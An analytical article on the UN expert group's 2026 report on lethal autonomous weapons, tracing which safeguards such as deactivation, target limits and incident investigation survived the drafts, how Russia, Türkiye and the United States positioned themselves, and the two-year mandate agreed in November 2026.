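UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two drafts of the final report, dated 7 July and 3 September. The experts adopted the report by consensus, officially on 4 September, without the restriction to military objects. In August, the ICRC had objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft had dropped the restriction.

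The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explaining the draft of 3 September to delegates. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against diluting it further. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood.

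The experts then weakened the text again. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but does not attribute each deletion to a particular state. Austria similarly complained the following week of last-minute changes by a few delegations, which it did not name. Both favour binding rules and had reason to be disappointed, but many delegations had welcomed the draft of 3 September, which supports their account that only a minority resisted.

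Removing the references to design matters particularly for fail-safes. A commander can shorten a mission or move its boundary on the day, but can't add a separate timer or a second receiver to a munition built without one. A rule that covers only use can still forbid the commander to launch such a munition over a town, but by then the army has already paid for it and may have nothing else.

The surviving text also contains a rule about the machine's freedom to change its mission. Türkiye explained its understanding of this rule on the last day, so the rule was still in the text a few hours before adoption. The chair had found words such as "substantially" ambiguous and replaced them with "material", though that doesn't seem much clearer.

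The adopted report probably retains the measure on deactivation and self-destruction, but the evidence is indirect and does not show the wording. The December draft contained five measures on human control. In August the ICRC urged states to keep four and criticised the removal of the fifth, the restriction on targets, so deactivation was probably among the four. On 3 September the chair did not mention removing it, and Human Rights Watch does not include it in its list of deletions.

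The chair seems to have shortened the requirement to investigate incidents. He said on 3 September that he had reduced one paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". This was probably the investigation paragraph, which came at the end of the December text and referred to states' internal mechanisms.

| Safeguard | US directive, 2023 | Draft of December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
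|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | It must end the engagement or ask an operator if it can't stay within its limits | Timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Probably kept, but unconfirmed |
| Limits on time and area | As the commander and operator intend | Yes, with limits on targets and the number of engagements | Probably kept; exact wording unconfirmed |
| Changes to the mission | No separate rule | No significant change without a human | Still there on the last day, in revised words |
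| Only certain military targets | No | Only "military objects" | Removed |
| Investigating incidents | No separate rule, though the department collects data after fielding | Yes, if the law may have been broken | Apparently shortened |

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon determines when these safeguards apply. On the last day, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. According to the United Nations transcript, the experts had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. A battery like Patriot would therefore probably count even while its operators approve every shot. Counting such systems is useful because designers have to build the safeguards for automatic mode before anyone switches it on.

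### Why Russia and Türkiye resist common rules

Russia accepts that humanitarian law applies in full and that human control helps to ensure compliance, but it told a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide the forms and methods of control themselves. According to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia also saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions and said that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war.

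Some autonomous weapons could identify a tank more reliably than a frightened soldier. This is a weak argument against fail-safes, because a weapon that usually does better than a soldier can still need a way to stop when it fails. The argument for letting each state choose its own methods is stronger, since an underwater vehicle and a ship's gun need different devices. But a state could then describe almost anything as control, including a flight programmed hours earlier with no means of recall. A common rule could require a result, such as preventing further attacks after a fault, and let engineers choose the device.

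Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded detailed reservations, according to the United Nations. It holds that references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it reads each "must" in the report as applying to a state only within that state's existing obligations. It also opposes using the experts' work as a step towards a binding instrument.

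Türkiye is closer to the ICRC on constant control than its opposition to a treaty suggests, since neither asks for human approval of each strike. They differ more on what the weapon may do afterwards. Türkiye reads the rule on mission changes as allowing autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

Navigation raises few difficulties, since a drone may need to change course to avoid hitting a hill. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean shooting at whatever seems to be attacking. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself. If the exception covers return fire, a human should at least decide in advance which objects the weapon may shoot at and how it can tell them from friendly or civilian aircraft.

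Türkiye also insists that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. A state has good reason to keep these from an enemy, who could use them to design decoys. But after an unintended attack, outside investigators may need them to find out why the weapon selected its target. A state could compromise by letting a few trusted experts inspect the software without publishing it, although a state at war may not trust anyone enough to allow this.

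### The American position

The United States' reasons are harder to establish. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules in November, but does not explain why.

The United States' own directive suggests that it does not object to the safeguards themselves. Reliability, traceability and explainability disappeared from the experts' text, but the Department of Defense lists "traceable" and "reliable" among its principles for AI and requires technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. It is not certain that American diplomats asked for these deletions. If they did, the most likely explanation is that the United States wants these standards to be policy, which it can revise, rather than international commitments. There is also a legal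 argument for the deletions. The chair said that some delegations did not regard terms in the affected paragraph as agreed concepts in humanitarian law or as having a shared interpretation.

A dispute within the United States also suggests that its government resists limits beyond existing law. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful. Because the dispute was with a supplier, it is only indirect evidence of what American diplomats wanted in Geneva, but it is consistent with the Pentagon general counsel's 2019 view that human control is only a means.

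### Safeguards that don't depend on stopping the weapon

The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

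Both would help when nobody can intervene. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that soldiers have just left. A weapon that may attack only tanks and warships should never target that bus. The restriction can still fail if the software mistakes the bus for a tank, so it does not replace a stop command.

It would also restrict armies heavily, because they could no longer use autonomous weapons against bridges or ordinary trucks that carry ammunition, even when these are lawful targets. A state that already uses drones against supply trucks will probably find that hard to accept.

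The case for excluding people as targets is stronger, because a self-destruct timer or a boundary does not protect a soldier who surrenders in front of the weapon. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. It also warns that police forces or criminals could acquire these weapons. If people were excluded, an army could still defend a trench with a gun whose operator approves each shot, but the gun could not fire if the operator were dead or cut off.

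Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. It would restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The scope of the ban would depend on what "meaningfully" means. A munition with a timer and no radio link could meet the December draft's requirement on deactivation, yet a campaigner could reasonably argue that nobody meaningfully controls it after launch. Someone who disagrees could point to the boundary and time limit that a commander chose before launch.

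### Two more years

The experts asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse their text and decide how the work should continue. Support for formal negotiations had grown by then. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, there were 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported binding rules midway through the conference. But the parties decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

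The conference in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Safak, the participants settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

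Experts could write a complete protocol under either verb, so the change matters less than it may seem. But a state that opposes binding rules can now take part for two years without having agreed that there should be any, and can still refuse them at the end. For the ICRC and the campaigners, the main problem is delay, because armies are already buying and using these weapons. Meeting a requirement for a separate stop circuit costs much less while a drone is being designed than after an army owns 50,000 of them.

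States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, without those that object. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, points to a resolution approved in October by a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. Russia has said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia and the United States could set stricter rules on recall and self-destruction, but would not bind either country.
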